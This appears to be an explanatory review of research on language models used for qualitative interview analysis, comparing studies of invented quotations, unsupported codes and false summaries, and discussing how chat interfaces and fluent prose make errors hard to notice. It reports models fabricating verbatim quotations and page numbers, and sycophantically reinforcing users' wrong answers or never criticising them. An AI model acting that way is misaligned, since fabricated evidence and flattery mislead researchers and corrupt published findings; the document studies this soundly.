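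De Paoli's comparison cannot establish the cause, because he changed the model, the access route and the randomness setting along with the procedure. He did not run the Copilot prompt on GPT-4o or try his own steps in Copilot, so the effect of each change is unknown. He also designed the procedure he tested and checked the quotations himself. Neither side was neutral, since Jowsey, Braun and colleagues wrote the open letter *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research* and De Paoli's paper argues against it.

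The Copilot result matters even if the prompt was bad. Jowsey and colleagues, who are researchers themselves, developed, piloted and refined the prompt as a team, and Copilot accepted it and returned finished analyses. Most of the qualitative researchers whom Schroeder and colleagues interviewed knew models mainly through a chat page, and people in that position can easily write a similar prompt. The 58% is evidence about handing a whole analysis to a 2024 chat assistant, whereas De Paoli's zero came from a staged procedure run by someone who had spent years building it.

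Other studies confirm that tools besides Copilot invent quotations, but they reveal little about how often. *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Qualitative Methods in Health Research* (Gierbolini-Rivera, Franco Silva and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 42 health studies found by December 2025. Five of these evaluated how well models extract quotations, and four of the five reported fabricated, paraphrased or wrongly attributed ones. Because a study with one bad quotation counts the same as a study with fifty, these figures don't give the share of quotations that were bad. Invented or paraphrased quotations persisted even in studies that had a procedure for verifying the output. Most of the evidence in the review concerns versions of ChatGPT, often GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which are now several generations old.

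### Unsupported codes and false summaries

In *Large language models for thematic analysis in healthcare research*, Hill, Dahil and colleagues (2026) checked whether each quotation was genuine and whether it supported its code. They used a 12,172-word transcript of one focus group, in which seven people with long-term health conditions discussed a proposed AI tool to support physical activity. In October 2025 the team gave the transcript to ChatGPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet through their APIs. They also used QualiGPT, a set of prompts that makes ChatGPT work as a qualitative analyst, through ChatGPT's web page.

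The instructions required a verbatim quotation and a segment number for every code, and ruled out coding anything said by the researchers who ran the group. After the inductive analysis, a researcher compared each cited segment with the transcript and its code, and rated it a full match, a partial match or no match. The counts were as follows.

| Segments cited as evidence | ChatGPT-5 | QualiGPT | Claude 4 Sonnet |
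|---|---|---|---|
| Full match | 31 | 45 | 71 |
| Partial match | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| No match | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Researcher's speech coded | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 34 | 55 | 79 |

Hill and colleagues calculated three error rates from these counts, each wider than the one before:

strict = no match / total

expanded = (no match + researcher's speech) / total

comprehensive = (no match + researcher's speech + partial match) / total

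For QualiGPT, the strict rate is 2/55, or 3.6%. Adding the five segments of researchers' speech gives 7/55, or 12.7%, and adding the three partial matches gives 10/55, or 18.2%. The published rates are averages of the three tools' percentages:

| Rate | ChatGPT-5 | QualiGPT | Claude 4 Sonnet | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.0% | 3.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Expanded | 2.9% | 12.7% | 10.1% | 8.6% |
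| Comprehensive | 8.8% | 18.2% | 10.1% | 12.4% |

The strict rate of 1.2%, which the paper calls the hallucination rate, is based on two segments from one tool. Fourteen of the 21 errors of all kinds present researchers' speech as evidence of what patients think. Hill and colleagues class these errors as failures to follow instructions. In a sense they are, but they are also false claims about the transcript, which labelled the speakers clearly. The expanded rate is the better guide to how often a model's evidence is wrong. Partial matches are less serious, since most are borderline readings.

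QualiGPT did worst on all three rates, and it was the only tool the team used through a web page. That fits the suspicion that chat pages produce more errors, but QualiGPT also adds its own prompts to the task, so this comparison, like De Paoli's, doesn't isolate the effect of the interface. The topic may also partly explain the low strict rate. Hill and colleagues point out that AI in healthcare is widely discussed and probably well represented in training data, and they expect models to do worse on less familiar or more emotionally complex subjects. In a separate deductive task, the models agreed with an expert panel about as often as two human analysts did.

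In *Deductively coding psychosocial autopsy interview data*, Balt, Salmi and colleagues (2025) counted errors in a model's summaries of 38 Dutch interviews with people who had lost someone to suicide. To protect this sensitive data, they ran Llama 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on their own server. The model could take in only about 8,000 tokens, and some interviews ran to 30,000 words, so software moved a window of up to 300 words through each interview, and the model classified each window by whether it mentioned a given topic. The prompt included one example passage that mentioned the topic and one that did not. The model then summarised the selected passages for each of 33 codes in each interview, producing 1,254 summaries. Two researchers compared these with summaries of the passages that human coders had picked.

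At least 16 of the summaries (1.3%) were factually wrong or were based on data that did not exist. Balt and colleagues found them easy to recognise because they were clearly inconsistent with the rest of the output. The invented content often copied sentence patterns from the examples in the prompt, which suggests that examples can cause errors.

The 1.3% does not include omissions or irrelevant additions. The model omitted crucial information in at least 38 cases (3.0%) and added material that was true but irrelevant to the code in at least 247 (19.7%). Balt and colleagues also describe two kinds of mistake without counting them. The model sometimes confused who had done what, and it sometimes gave the wrong occasion as a person's last contact with the deceased, because a phrase such as "last time I saw her at work" misled it when the later meeting was mentioned outside the window. Both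 kinds of statement contradict the interviews, so the share of summaries with something false in them was probably above 1.3%. The rapid review describes the same 1.3% as hallucinated or miscoded content, which is broader than what Balt and colleagues counted.

The study examined miscoding separately. When the model judged individual passages, it applied a code in 1,219 cases where the researchers had not, and failed to apply a code in 325 cases where they had. Many of the 1,219 may be defensible, because the researchers often picked only the best-fitting code, while the model accepted every code that fitted at all.

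Researchers who analyse confidential interviews have reason to use models that run on their own machines, and these are usually smaller. Many also compress the models by quantization, which stores a model's internal numbers with fewer bits. Adeseye, Isoaho and Adeseye (2026), in *Improving Quantized Model Performance in Qualitative Analysis with Multi-Pass Prompt Verification*, tested compressed versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 82 interviews about privacy at work. The more heavily compressed versions often hallucinated more, especially when interviewees without expert knowledge used unclear terms. Making the model check its themes and counts before it moved to the next transcript reduced the errors. Even the uncompressed model produced hallucinations, which two researchers had to correct by hand.

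Adeseye and colleagues define the hallucination rate as the share of the model's statements that are unsupported. They accept a quotation if a program scores its meaning as at least 0.80 similar to a transcript passage, on a scale where 1 is identical. A paraphrase such as "Switching back to days is exhausting" might well pass, although Nurse 15 never used those words. Jowsey and colleagues would have recorded the same sentence as modified.

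### Why the rates differ

| Study | Model and date | Material | Request | Counted as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jowsey and colleagues | Copilot, September 2024 | Five published health datasets | Whole dataset and whole analysis in one prompt | Quotation not in the data | 57.5% of quotations (mean of five datasets) |
| De Paoli | GPT-4o by API, December 2025 | One of the same datasets | One interview and one step at a time | Quotation not in the data | 0 of 21 sampled quotations; 4 shortened |
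| Hill and colleagues | ChatGPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet by API, QualiGPT by web page, October 2025 | One focus group | Codes, each with a quotation and segment number | No match; then also researchers' speech; then also partial matches | 1.2%, 8.6% and 12.4% of coded segments (means of three tools) |
| Balt and colleagues | Llama 3 70B on a local server, published February 2025 | 38 Dutch interviews | Summary of selected passages for one code at a time | Summary factually wrong or based on non-existent data | At least 16 of 1,254 summaries (1.3%) |

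In the three studies with low rates, the model received a limited amount of relevant text (one interview, one focus group or a set of selected passages). Copilot received a whole dataset, and its reliance on the opening pages suggests that it made little use of the rest. A model that must supply quotations from text it has not processed can only invent them. This is the most plausible reason for the gap between 58% and the other rates, although the compact parenting dataset shows that it can't be the only one.

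The required output probably mattered too. Hill and colleagues required a segment number with each quotation, so the model had to link each one to a place in the transcript. De Paoli asked for each code and its quotation together, while the interview was in the prompt. The Copilot prompt called for a short final report with quotations to support the themes. A model can satisfy that request by writing a theme first and then generating a quotation to fit it.

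The rates depend on what each study counted. Jowsey and colleagues checked only whether quotations existed, so a genuine quotation counted as correct even under a theme it did not support. Their 58% could therefore understate the share of Copilot's evidence that was unsound. Balt and colleagues counted whole summaries, which can contain several statements, so their rate could overstate the share of statements that were wrong. None of the four studies gives a rate for invented patterns, such as a false difference between two groups of participants, or for false accounts of procedure.

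In the rota study, these rates would mean very different amounts of correction. At Copilot's average, about 170 of the 300 quotations would be invented. At the rates in De Paoli's sample, none would be invented, but about 57 would have words missing. For the 2,000 coded segments, Hill and colleagues' strict rate implies 24 errors, the expanded rate 172 and the comprehensive rate 248. None of these figures is a reliable forecast. Across Jowsey and colleagues' five datasets, fabrication ranged from none to total, and the nurses' interviews could fall anywhere in that range.

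### The newest models

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to report an error rate for quotations or codes from a model released since mid-2026. The newest models in the table are ChatGPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, which Hill and colleagues tested more than a year ago.

*Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (Markelius, Dogan and colleagues, August 2026) tested a somewhat later model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 31 interviews with disabled university students who had tried a robot and a voice assistant as sources of support. The team gave Claude one phase of the analysis at a time and split the early phases into four batches, because they expected worse output from too much text at once. They then measured how closely Claude's grouping of the students' remarks matched a human analyst's. The themes scored 0.23, where 0 is chance and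 1 is perfect agreement. The two analyses were therefore quite different, but the score can't show which of Claude's codes lacked support.

In one of their examples, a student worried that robots might have unintended "agendas and viewpoints, like sexism, racism, and ableism". The human analyst coded this as "Concern over ableism and other biases", and Claude coded it as "Concern about AI bias and discrimination". Markelius and colleagues object that Claude added a word the student had not used and dropped "ableism", the word that mattered most in a study of disability. The criticism is fair, but the passage supports Claude's code, so the code is a poor label rather than a hallucination.

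Claude Fable 5 got a perfect result on Dilmegani's benchmark for invented evidence, so newer models may well invent fewer quotations. The result is weaker evidence that they produce fewer unsupported codes.

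## Why a natural interface makes the errors easy to miss

An error that nobody notices can become a published finding. An invented quote such as "I feel like a ghost in this hospital" looks just like something a nurse said unless someone searches the transcripts for it. Many researchers use models through a chat page, where requesting a complicated analysis is as easy as asking a colleague a question, and that ease may make errors harder to notice.

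### What a chat page leaves out of sight

A chat page shows a model's words but not the probabilities behind them. Users have to judge from the language alone how likely an answer is to be right, as *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) points out. In its made-up example, a model gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.46, but a person who reads the model's explanation puts the chance at 0.95. In the rota study, the sentence "Night nurses felt abandoned by management" would read the same whether it was supported by nine interviews or one ambiguous remark. *Beyond Hallucinations* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2025), an essay with no data of its own, argues that polished language hides the lack of grounding because people readily mistake fluency for understanding.

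When a researcher uploads a file, the page usually displays its name next to the message, so the model appears to have the whole document even if the software passes on only a few blocks of text. Copilot's reports in Jowsey and colleagues' study looked complete even though they relied on the opening pages. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) surveyed 63 computer-engineering students, some of whom had noticed models ignoring attached files altogether.

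People may also assume that a model is safe when it works on text they supply. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) quotes a participant who felt at little risk because they only used LLMs to shorten or rearrange their own writing. That participant could recognise changes to a text they had written, but a researcher who asks for a summary of 24 interviews would find changes harder to recognise, especially if someone else did the interviewing. Another participant lost trust in ChatGPT after seeing an example of a hallucination during the survey, "especially because I had a lot of texts summarized".

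In research, quotation marks mean that somebody copied the words from a record. A model generates the marks in the same way as the words between them, so they do not guarantee that anything was copied. Researchers have read thousands of real quotations in this format, so they probably tend to trust invented ones out of habit. A label such as "Nurse 15, page 6" makes a quotation look more authentic, but Vikan and colleagues found that a model can invent the page number too.

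The page can also hide which model is running. In *Technological reflexivity in practice*, the sociologist Wheeler (2026) describes choosing GPT-4.5 in a paid ChatGPT account, but the service kept switching her to GPT-4o, often mid-session and without warning. She realised that the two models might apply her categories differently and started again with the more stable one. A model can also change while keeping its name. Törnberg (2024), in *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, cites evidence that ChatGPT's models gave different results to the same instructions over time, without users being told. If a service switched models after Nurse 12 in the rota study, one model would code all the day nurses and another all the night nurses, and the switch alone could produce a difference between the groups.

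A researcher who doubts a finding can ask the model about it, but the reply may only make the finding look stronger. One of Shoufan and Esmaeil's students said that a model "gave me an incorrect answer and kept digging deeper". Another found that a model adopted the student's own solution even when it was wrong. Both responses would be expected from a program that continues a conversation. If the researcher asks for more evidence of "loss of control", the model will likely produce more, real or invented, and if the researcher sounds unconvinced, it will likely apologize and offer a different theme. Neither reply shows that the model has checked the theme against the transcripts again. One of the qualitative researchers interviewed by Schroeder and colleagues complained that ChatGPT "never criticizes me", even after repeated requests for criticism.

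Finally, a chat page has no setup step. To send transcripts through an API, a researcher usually has to name a model, decide how to divide the text and choose an output format. On a chat page, the researcher can type "What are the main themes?" and get an answer at once. Schroeder and colleagues call this intuitive "yet completely unguided". The researcher has not decided whether the codes should come from a codebook or from the data, or how many nurses must share a concern before it becomes a theme. The output still reflects a choice on each point, and the researcher may never find out what it was.

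### Software that links each code to a passage

Researchers have used specialised programs for qualitative analysis since the 1980s. The traditional versions of NVivo and MAXQDA link each code to its passages, so clicking on a code shows every passage it was applied to, copied from the file. The researcher can still choose a bad code, but this function can't return words that nobody said. In a study with 24 transcripts, for example, someone who doubts the code "Felt consulted" can click on it and read "They sent a form round before Christmas". If a chat interface gives the same code without a reference, they have to search the transcripts themselves.

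Wheeler compared MAXQDA, NVivo and ChatGPT while analysing a survey about climate change and sustainability. More than 1,300 people aged 8 to 25 had each completed four sentences about Alex, an imaginary person their own age in 2050, giving over 5,000 short responses. The sentences covered what Alex likes to do, worries about, needs to know how to do, and thinks of people alive today. Wheeler also used the AI features in MAXQDA and NVivo, so the comparison covers both the older functions and how each program presents a model's output.

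| Program | How it displayed the survey | What came with the AI output |
|---|---|---|
| MAXQDA | One document per participant, containing all four answers | Links to the source text, and comments explaining the codes |
| NVivo | A spreadsheet, in which a coded segment led back to a single cell | No explanation of how the program had arrived at its summaries and codes |
| ChatGPT | A spreadsheet uploaded to a project, alongside the conversation | No links between codes, data and notes |

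ChatGPT did better than NVivo in letting Wheeler write prompts that returned each code next to the responses it covered. Some of the groupings made her think harder about the range of emotions in the data. With the responses in view, she could also see what ChatGPT had left out. For example, it did not code a 12-year-old's comment about people living today that "they must have been so bored", although Wheeler thought the comment belonged under ChatGPT's own code "Strangeness/Underdevelopment".

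She then asked ChatGPT to sort 50 participants' full sets of answers into types. One type was the "Burdened Fixer", who imagines Alex having to repair the damage left by earlier generations. ChatGPT assigned it to a 17-year-old whose Alex plays hockey, worries about her future and needs to know how to run a household because schools still don't teach students about taxes. Wheeler objects that the type flattened differences in tone and imposed coherence where there may have been none. The problem here seems more basic, because apart from an outdated curriculum, the answers mention nothing that an earlier generation left for Alex to repair. The label therefore comes close to an unsupported code, but a reader who saw only the type's name and definition would have no reason to suspect this.

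The older programs also had faults. NVivo's AI assistant coded only part of the data, without explanation. Character limits made MAXQDA's AI coding largely unusable. If a researcher had already written a memo (a note on the analysis), NVivo added its AI summary to that memo, and the researcher had to work out which words the AI had generated.

Wheeler's article is one researcher's account of her own work, not a controlled test. She mostly used different tools for different questions. For example, she used NVivo's AI assistant to code the answers about what Alex needs to know, and ChatGPT to code a small sample of the answers about people alive today. MAXQDA comes out best in the article, and Wheeler is a MAXQDA trainer, which gives her free access to the software but no pay. The article is good evidence that the programs differ in what they let a researcher trace, but it doesn't establish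 that people who use MAXQDA miss fewer errors.

The two kinds of software are also becoming less distinct. ATLAS.ti, another established program, added a connection in 2026 that lets outside AI assistants work with a project, according to Lumivero's *State of AI in Qualitative Research*. Researchers could therefore chat with an assistant about properly linked data. Catching errors depends on whether they can trace an output back to a passage, and a chat window doesn't rule that out.

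### What researchers say about chat tools

More of the people Schroeder and colleagues interviewed thought models were helpful for brainstorming than for coding, which ChatGPT's web page was not designed for. Several described ChatGPT as they might a person, calling it a "thought partner" or saying that using it was "almost like working with another person". One praised the lack of friction between the researcher and the data. The comparison with a colleague is risky because a colleague who presents the themes of 24 interviews has normally read all of them, and a model may not have.

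The same interviews contain evidence that researchers are not easily fooled. Seven of the twenty stressed that checking the output was key to using it with confidence, and three said that not checking was unacceptable. One described ChatGPT's initial codes as so abstract that they were "not trustworthy at all". But these are statements of principle, and Schroeder and colleagues did not observe anyone checking. Sixteen of the twenty were doctoral students, who may work more closely with their transcripts than a senior researcher with a large team.

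Two interviewees thought they would recognise a misreading because they had collected the data themselves. This is plausible for some errors. A researcher who sat with Nurse 15 for an hour may well remember that she never spoke about isolation. But this protection weakens as a study grows, and anyone who joins only for the analysis lacks it. Using a model can weaken it further. Drawing on Nguyen-Trung and Friese, Glessmer (2026), a blogger who discusses research methods, writes that researchers who skip manual coding do not get to know their data well. Some of the time a model saves is time the researcher would have spent learning the data well enough to catch the model's mistakes.

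Törnberg warns that the "ostensible simplicity" of language models can mislead, as can the resemblance to working with a human coder. He advises researchers never to use a web interface for annotation (attaching labels to texts), because web interfaces don't let users set the model's parameters or control its version, and they offer too little protection for private or copyrighted data. These reasons mostly concern reproducibility and privacy. An API returns equally fluent prose, so switching to one doesn't by itself make a false statement easier to notice. But an API does make it easier to store each passage in a table next to its label, where a person can compare the two.

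When a chat tool gives poor results, the usual advice is to write a better prompt. Nguyen and Welch (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Data Analysis*, object that this exaggerates what the models can do, hides their limits and blames users for the technology's failings. Glessmer (2025) quotes the passage with approval. De Paoli's re-analysis suggests that procedure makes a difference, so the advice isn't simply wrong. But a researcher who believes that every bad output comes from a bad prompt may keep rewriting the prompt until the output looks right. If nobody checks the transcripts along the way, this selects for plausible answers, whether or not they are accurate.

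*“Conversing” With Qualitative Data* (Hayes, 2025) presents the ability to ask targeted questions about the material and probe for context as one of the main attractions of using language models alongside human expertise. Being able to ask questions easily could also help researchers find errors. For example, a researcher can ask which nurses said that handovers were unsafe and then check each one against the data. This check is necessary because the model's list may also contain errors.

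Ease of use doesn't always produce trust. *Qualitative Coding Analysis through Open-Source Large Language Models* (Ngo, Nguyen Van et al., 2026) tested a qualitative coding tool. Users rated it highly for usability, but their trust was conditional, and they questioned how well it handled nuance. They were also unsure whether their data was safe, even though the tool ran on their own computers.

### Experiments on noticing errors

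Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people can tell from a model's explanation whether its answer is right. They recruited 301 adults in the United States through an online panel. Each participant saw questions with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered 350 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of school and professional knowledge, and got 55% and 50% right. GPT-4o answered 336 trivia questions and got 63% right.

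The study measures two gaps between people and the model. The calibration gap is the difference between people's confidence in the model's answers and the model's own confidence, calculated from its token probabilities. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well people and the model separate right answers from wrong ones. In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' default explanations and tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. In the second, 179 participants read explanations with three levels of expressed confidence and three lengths. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

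The first result needs some qualification because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately chose questions from across the range of model confidence, so the models made far more errors than they would on a typical set. A person used to mostly correct answers would look overconfident on such a test. Most participants also lacked the knowledge to judge the multiple-choice answers for themselves. The effect of length doesn't depend on the overall error rate in the same way, and it is more worrying for interpretive analysis because a chat assistant can easily add three paragraphs of discussion to a theme without adding any evidence.

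Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, tested whether people notice false statements and whether a warning helps. They used GPT-3.5 to write three answers to each of 54 general-knowledge questions: a genuine one, one with a subtle fabrication and one with an obvious fabrication. One question asked what colour the sun is when viewed from space. The genuine answer was white, the subtle fabrication was "a pale violet hue", and the obvious one was neon green, with mention of a secret kept by space agencies. Each of the 419 participants rated 18 answers, six of each kind, from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). About half saw a warning with every answer that it might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts.

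| Answer | Mean rating without warning | Mean rating with warning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.98 | 4.00 | +0.02 |
| Minor hallucination | 3.29 | 3.13 | −0.16 |
| Major hallucination | 2.56 | 2.30 | −0.26 |

Participants could partly tell the answers apart, as they rated the genuine answers highest and the major hallucinations lowest. But the minor hallucinations still scored above the midpoint of 3, with or without the warning. Detection is probably harder in interview research than in this experiment. Participants were told to judge accuracy, and they could use general knowledge to check a claim about the colour of the sun, whereas a researcher can't use it to work out that Nurse 15 said "It's the switching back that finishes me" rather than "Switching back to days is exhausting".

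Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, in December 2024 and January 2025. Of the 187 who used language models, 68% said they had come across hallucinations, 18% said they had not and 14% were unsure. Among those who had, 58% named poor content as the main sign. People can only report the errors they notice, so a survey like this leaves out the well-written ones, and the 18% who reported no hallucinations may have met some without recognising them.

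Hallucinations made some people more cautious. About half (49%) said their trust in the models was unchanged, 20% reported a small decrease and 31% a large one. Unchanged trust can be sensible in someone who was sceptical from the start. Only six people expressed unrestricted trust, and 11% said they consciously adjusted their trust to the situation, for example depending on whether the task was for work. Checking seems less common than caution. Ryser and colleagues cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on model output without verifying it.

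How users check also matters. Shoufan and Esmaeil asked their students in late 2025 how they identified hallucinations and obtained 96 usable comments. Just over half described an impression, such as an answer that seemed illogical, inconsistent or too general. The other 46% mentioned some form of verification, but in 30% of those cases the student went back to the same model, either repeating the question or asking for its sources or its confidence. Only about 31 of the 96 comments therefore described a check against something independent, such as lecture slides, a book or a test run of the code. The figures count comments, and one student could make several.

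Repeating a question can expose answers that change between attempts, but not an error that the model makes every time because of its prior. A reader's impressions are even less useful for catching invented patterns, which tend to be believable. For example, "Night nurses worried about patient safety more than day nurses did" is neither illogical nor inconsistent, and many hospital researchers would have predicted it.

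### How much of the problem is the interface

The experiments by Steyvers and colleagues and by Nahar and colleagues show that people give too much credit to fluent answers, especially long ones. Both presented text in an online questionnaire and neither compared interfaces, so their results would also apply to a model's prose in a spreadsheet or an email. The argument that other features of a chat page, such as the uploaded file and the missing setup step, make errors easy to miss rests on Wheeler's experience, users' reports and reasoning about how the software works.

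The participants were also lay people, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. Qualitative researchers have more training in returning to a source, and they have the transcripts in front of them. But their task is harder, because they can't look up the correct reading of Nurse 18's "It's fine" the way someone can look up a fact about the sun. Better models could help or hurt, because they make fewer mistakes overall but also fewer of the clumsy ones that prompted Ryser and colleagues' participants to become careful. A researcher who finds nothing wrong in the first twenty checks may understandably stop checking.

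To test this directly, an experimenter could give qualitative researchers the same transcripts and the same model output, with a known number of planted errors, and vary only the interface. In the rota study, the experimenter could alter 30 of the 300 quotations, an error rate of 10%. One group would read the output on a chat page and another in a program that opens the transcript at each quotation. After a fixed time, both groups would mark the errors they had found and estimate the overall error rate. If the chat group estimated 2% and the other group 8%, the interface would matter. If both groups estimated 2%, the fluent text itself would be the more likely cause. Both groups need identical output because the interface can also change how many errors the model makes.

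### Warnings, highlighting and linked sources

The simplest remedy is a standing notice that the model can make mistakes. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, such a notice lowered ratings of false answers by at most about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not make people distrust the genuine answers, so it does no obvious harm. But users quickly get used to notices. In *HILL*, Leiser, Eckhardt and colleagues (2024) showed nine people a mock-up chat page that opened with a disclaimer, and seven said the disclaimer served no purpose, mostly because they already knew what it told them. A notice that applies equally to every sentence also doesn't help a researcher decide which of 300 quotations to look up first.

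Steyvers and colleagues had more success when they changed the wording of the explanations to match the model's internal confidence. Each explanation began with an expression of doubt or certainty, depending on the probability of the answer. This narrowed both the calibration gap and the discrimination gap. The method would be hard to apply to themes. In a multiple-choice test, the researchers could read off the probability of the letter C, but a theme has no such number because the model could word the same idea in countless ways. For the trivia questions, they asked the model whether its proposed answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". A program could ask in the same way whether a passage supports a code, but the result would still be the model's judgement of its own work.

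HILL (Hallucination Identifier for Large Language Models) highlights possible errors and subjective statements in GPT-3.5's answers. It finds them by sending each answer back to GPT-3.5 with an instruction to act as an independent fact-checker. Leiser and colleagues tested it on 128 questions.

| GPT-3.5's answer | HILL highlighted something | HILL highlighted nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong (38 answers) | 24 | 14 |
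| Correct (90 answers) | 28 | 62 |

Of the 52 answers with a highlight, 46% were wrong, compared with 18% of the 76 answers without one. A researcher with limited time would do well to check the highlighted answers first, but 18% is still high enough that the absence of a highlight is a poor reason to skip a check. A newer model would probably be a better fact-checker than GPT-3.5.

HILL also displayed a confidence score out of 100, but the score barely distinguished correct answers, which averaged 83.8, from wrong ones, which averaged 82.4. Nevertheless, many of the five people whom Leiser and colleagues interviewed about the finished tool saw the score as its most important feature. In a separate survey, 17 people rated the validity of HILL at 6.0 out of 7 and that of ChatGPT at 4.8, although HILL's answers came from the same kind of model. They were also less critical of factual statements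 when HILL presented them. Leiser and colleagues acknowledge that this could increase overreliance whenever the tool misses an error. The samples are tiny, but the result fits a general worry that people become less careful when they believe a safety feature is checking for them.

Linked sources appear to pose the same problem. In the mock-ups, six of the nine participants chose source links as one of their favourite features. One of the later interviewees said that even a link to Wikipedia "increases confidence", because they assumed that the model had extracted its answer from that page. But HILL asked GPT-3.5 for supporting web addresses after the model had written the answer. The program then kept every address that opened, without checking whether the page supported the claim. A single working link raised the source part of the confidence score from 0 to 0.5, out of a maximum of 1.

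In their review of earlier research, Ryser and colleagues similarly report that people tend to trust an answer more when it has references, even if the references are invented or irrelevant. Their trust usually falls once they check the references and find them wrong, so readers who never check are the most likely to be falsely reassured.

Links are still worth including, because without them a check takes so long that few people will do it. In interview research, a reference to "Interview 15" leaves the reader to search a whole transcript, and the model may invent a page number just as it may invent a quotation. A link helps most when ordinary software creates it and it opens the transcript at the exact words. Even then, the reader has to judge whether the passage supports the interpretation. If a link correctly leads from "Felt consulted" to "They sent a form round before Christmas", the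 reader still has to notice that the nurse never mentioned how she felt.

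## Which parts of an analysis to give to a model

A researcher can avoid some errors by not giving a model the tasks that cause them, so the choice of tasks comes before the choice of model, prompt or software. It also determines how much checking the study will need, because a program can search for a quotation in seconds, but a person may need days to test a theme. Some researchers would not use a model at all, at least for certain methods.

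### The case for giving it nothing

The best-known statement of this view is the open letter by Jowsey and colleagues, which *Qualitative Inquiry* published online in December 2025. Jowsey also led the Copilot study, and two co-authors, Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, developed reflexive thematic analysis. The letter has 419 signatories, from 32 countries according to its abstract and 38 according to Goh (2026) in *Qualitative researchers’ AI rejection is based on identity, not reason*. Goh doesn't explain his figure, so 32 is the safer number.

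The letter's main argument is that a language model predicts likely words without understanding the world or the language, so it can't make meaning. Reflexive analysis consists of making meaning, which requires a "subjective, positioned, and reflexive researcher" who reads the data from a particular position in the world and examines how that position affects the reading. A former night nurse and a hospital manager might hear Nurse 18's "It's fine, you get used to anything" differently, and each could explain why by examining their own working life, which a model doesn't have.

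The letter also objects to the harm that generative AI does to the environment and the workers who filter toxic content. In a passage that Glessmer (2026) quotes in *Currently reading Jowsey et al. (2025)*, the signatories call this an ethical concern more than a methodological one, so the objection would hold even if models read transcripts perfectly.

The letter calls generative AI inappropriate in all phases of reflexive work, "including initial coding", so a researcher could not even ask a model for first codes and discard most of them. It is more permissive about other work and accepts that word-counting techniques such as content analysis can be automated. De Paoli reads the letter as a blanket rejection, because one sentence states that qualitative research as a whole "should remain a distinctly human practice". The abstract limits the claim to reflexive approaches, which seems the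 fairer reading. In the rota study, the letter would rule out using a model to develop reflexive themes about belonging. Its objection applies much less to a researcher who only wants to count the nurses who mention childcare.

Nguyen and Welch argue against a wider range of uses in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Data Analysis*. They say a language model can only replicate patterns in its training data. In their view, the resulting limits come from the design of the network, so better prompts, larger models and technical improvements can't remove them. They also tested the claims made for these tools. According to *GenAI Is No Silver Bullet for Qualitative Research in Software Engineering* (Ernst and Treude, 2026), Nguyen and Welch found AI useful for locating specifics but poor at high-level summaries, and it needed extensive oversight. They consider it risky to trust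 a model as a neutral instrument because nobody can fully explain how it arrives at its output. They conclude that interpreting meaning is the essence of qualitative analysis and "an inherently human capability".

The claim that nothing can reduce the limits is the weakest step in the argument, at least as it applies to false statements. The models that invented most of their quotations generate text in the same basic way as those that invented almost none, so the design alone doesn't determine the error rate. But the conclusion about interpretation doesn't depend on that claim.

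### Two objections that people run together

Nguyen and Welch object that models produce false or unsupported statements. They also argue that nothing a model produces is an interpretation, however accurate it is.

Suppose a model analysed the rota interviews, and checking showed that all 300 quotations it returned were verbatim and all 2,000 codes fitted their definitions. That would answer the accuracy objection for this output, but the interpretation objection would be as strong as before. Someone who has no objection in principle to machines interpreting data should still reject an analysis in which half the quotations are invented.

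An agreement score can't settle the matter either. Glessmer (2026) reports in *Currently reading Nguyen-Trung & Friese (2026)* that Braun and Clarke reject the idea that coding can be accurate, because they hold that meaning is not fixed within the data. Nguyen-Trung and Friese, who favour using models, agree. They call it a textbook case of methodological incongruence to "prove" that AI works in reflexive research by measuring its agreement with a human coder. A different Friese (2026), at the London School of Economics, likewise argues that interpretation and measurement have different goals, though measurement may help with interpretation.

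People on both sides use evidence about accuracy to argue about interpretation. Goh answers the letter's claim about meaning partly by citing a study of 371 classroom transcripts in which a model reached 96% agreement with expert analysts. This is good evidence that the model could recognise what the experts counted as reasoning, but the signatories never denied that a program could match labels. Conversely, the invented quotations in the Copilot study are a strong reason to distrust that output, but they don't show that a model is incapable of interpretation, since a human researcher who invents quotations can still interpret.

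Whether the interpretation objection is right depends on what an interpretation is. If it is a reading that others can test against the transcripts and argue about, it doesn't matter who or what wrote it. But if it is something a person does and takes responsibility for, a model's output is at most a suggestion. A researcher could still take the suggestion "loss of control", return to the transcripts and defend the theme as their own, as they might with a colleague's idea.

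A ban on using models for initial coding rules this out. The best reason for such a strict rule may be that early codes influence what a researcher looks for afterwards, so the later reading is no longer fully theirs. This is plausible, and an experiment could test it by showing a model's codes to only some analysts before they read the transcripts. If the two groups developed equally varied themes, the case for excluding models from the earliest phase would be weaker.

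### Replies to the letter

Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Positions*, argue that rejecting generative AI entirely misunderstands current practice and could isolate qualitative research from wider developments. They compare it with established qualitative software and consider it a legitimate support in reflexive work if the researcher keeps close control. The comparison holds for storing and retrieving passages but is less convincing for proposing codes, because the software's older functions never suggested what a passage meant. Nguyen-Trung and Friese add that reflexivity has never required isolation, since researchers already think with the help of books, diagrams and colleagues.

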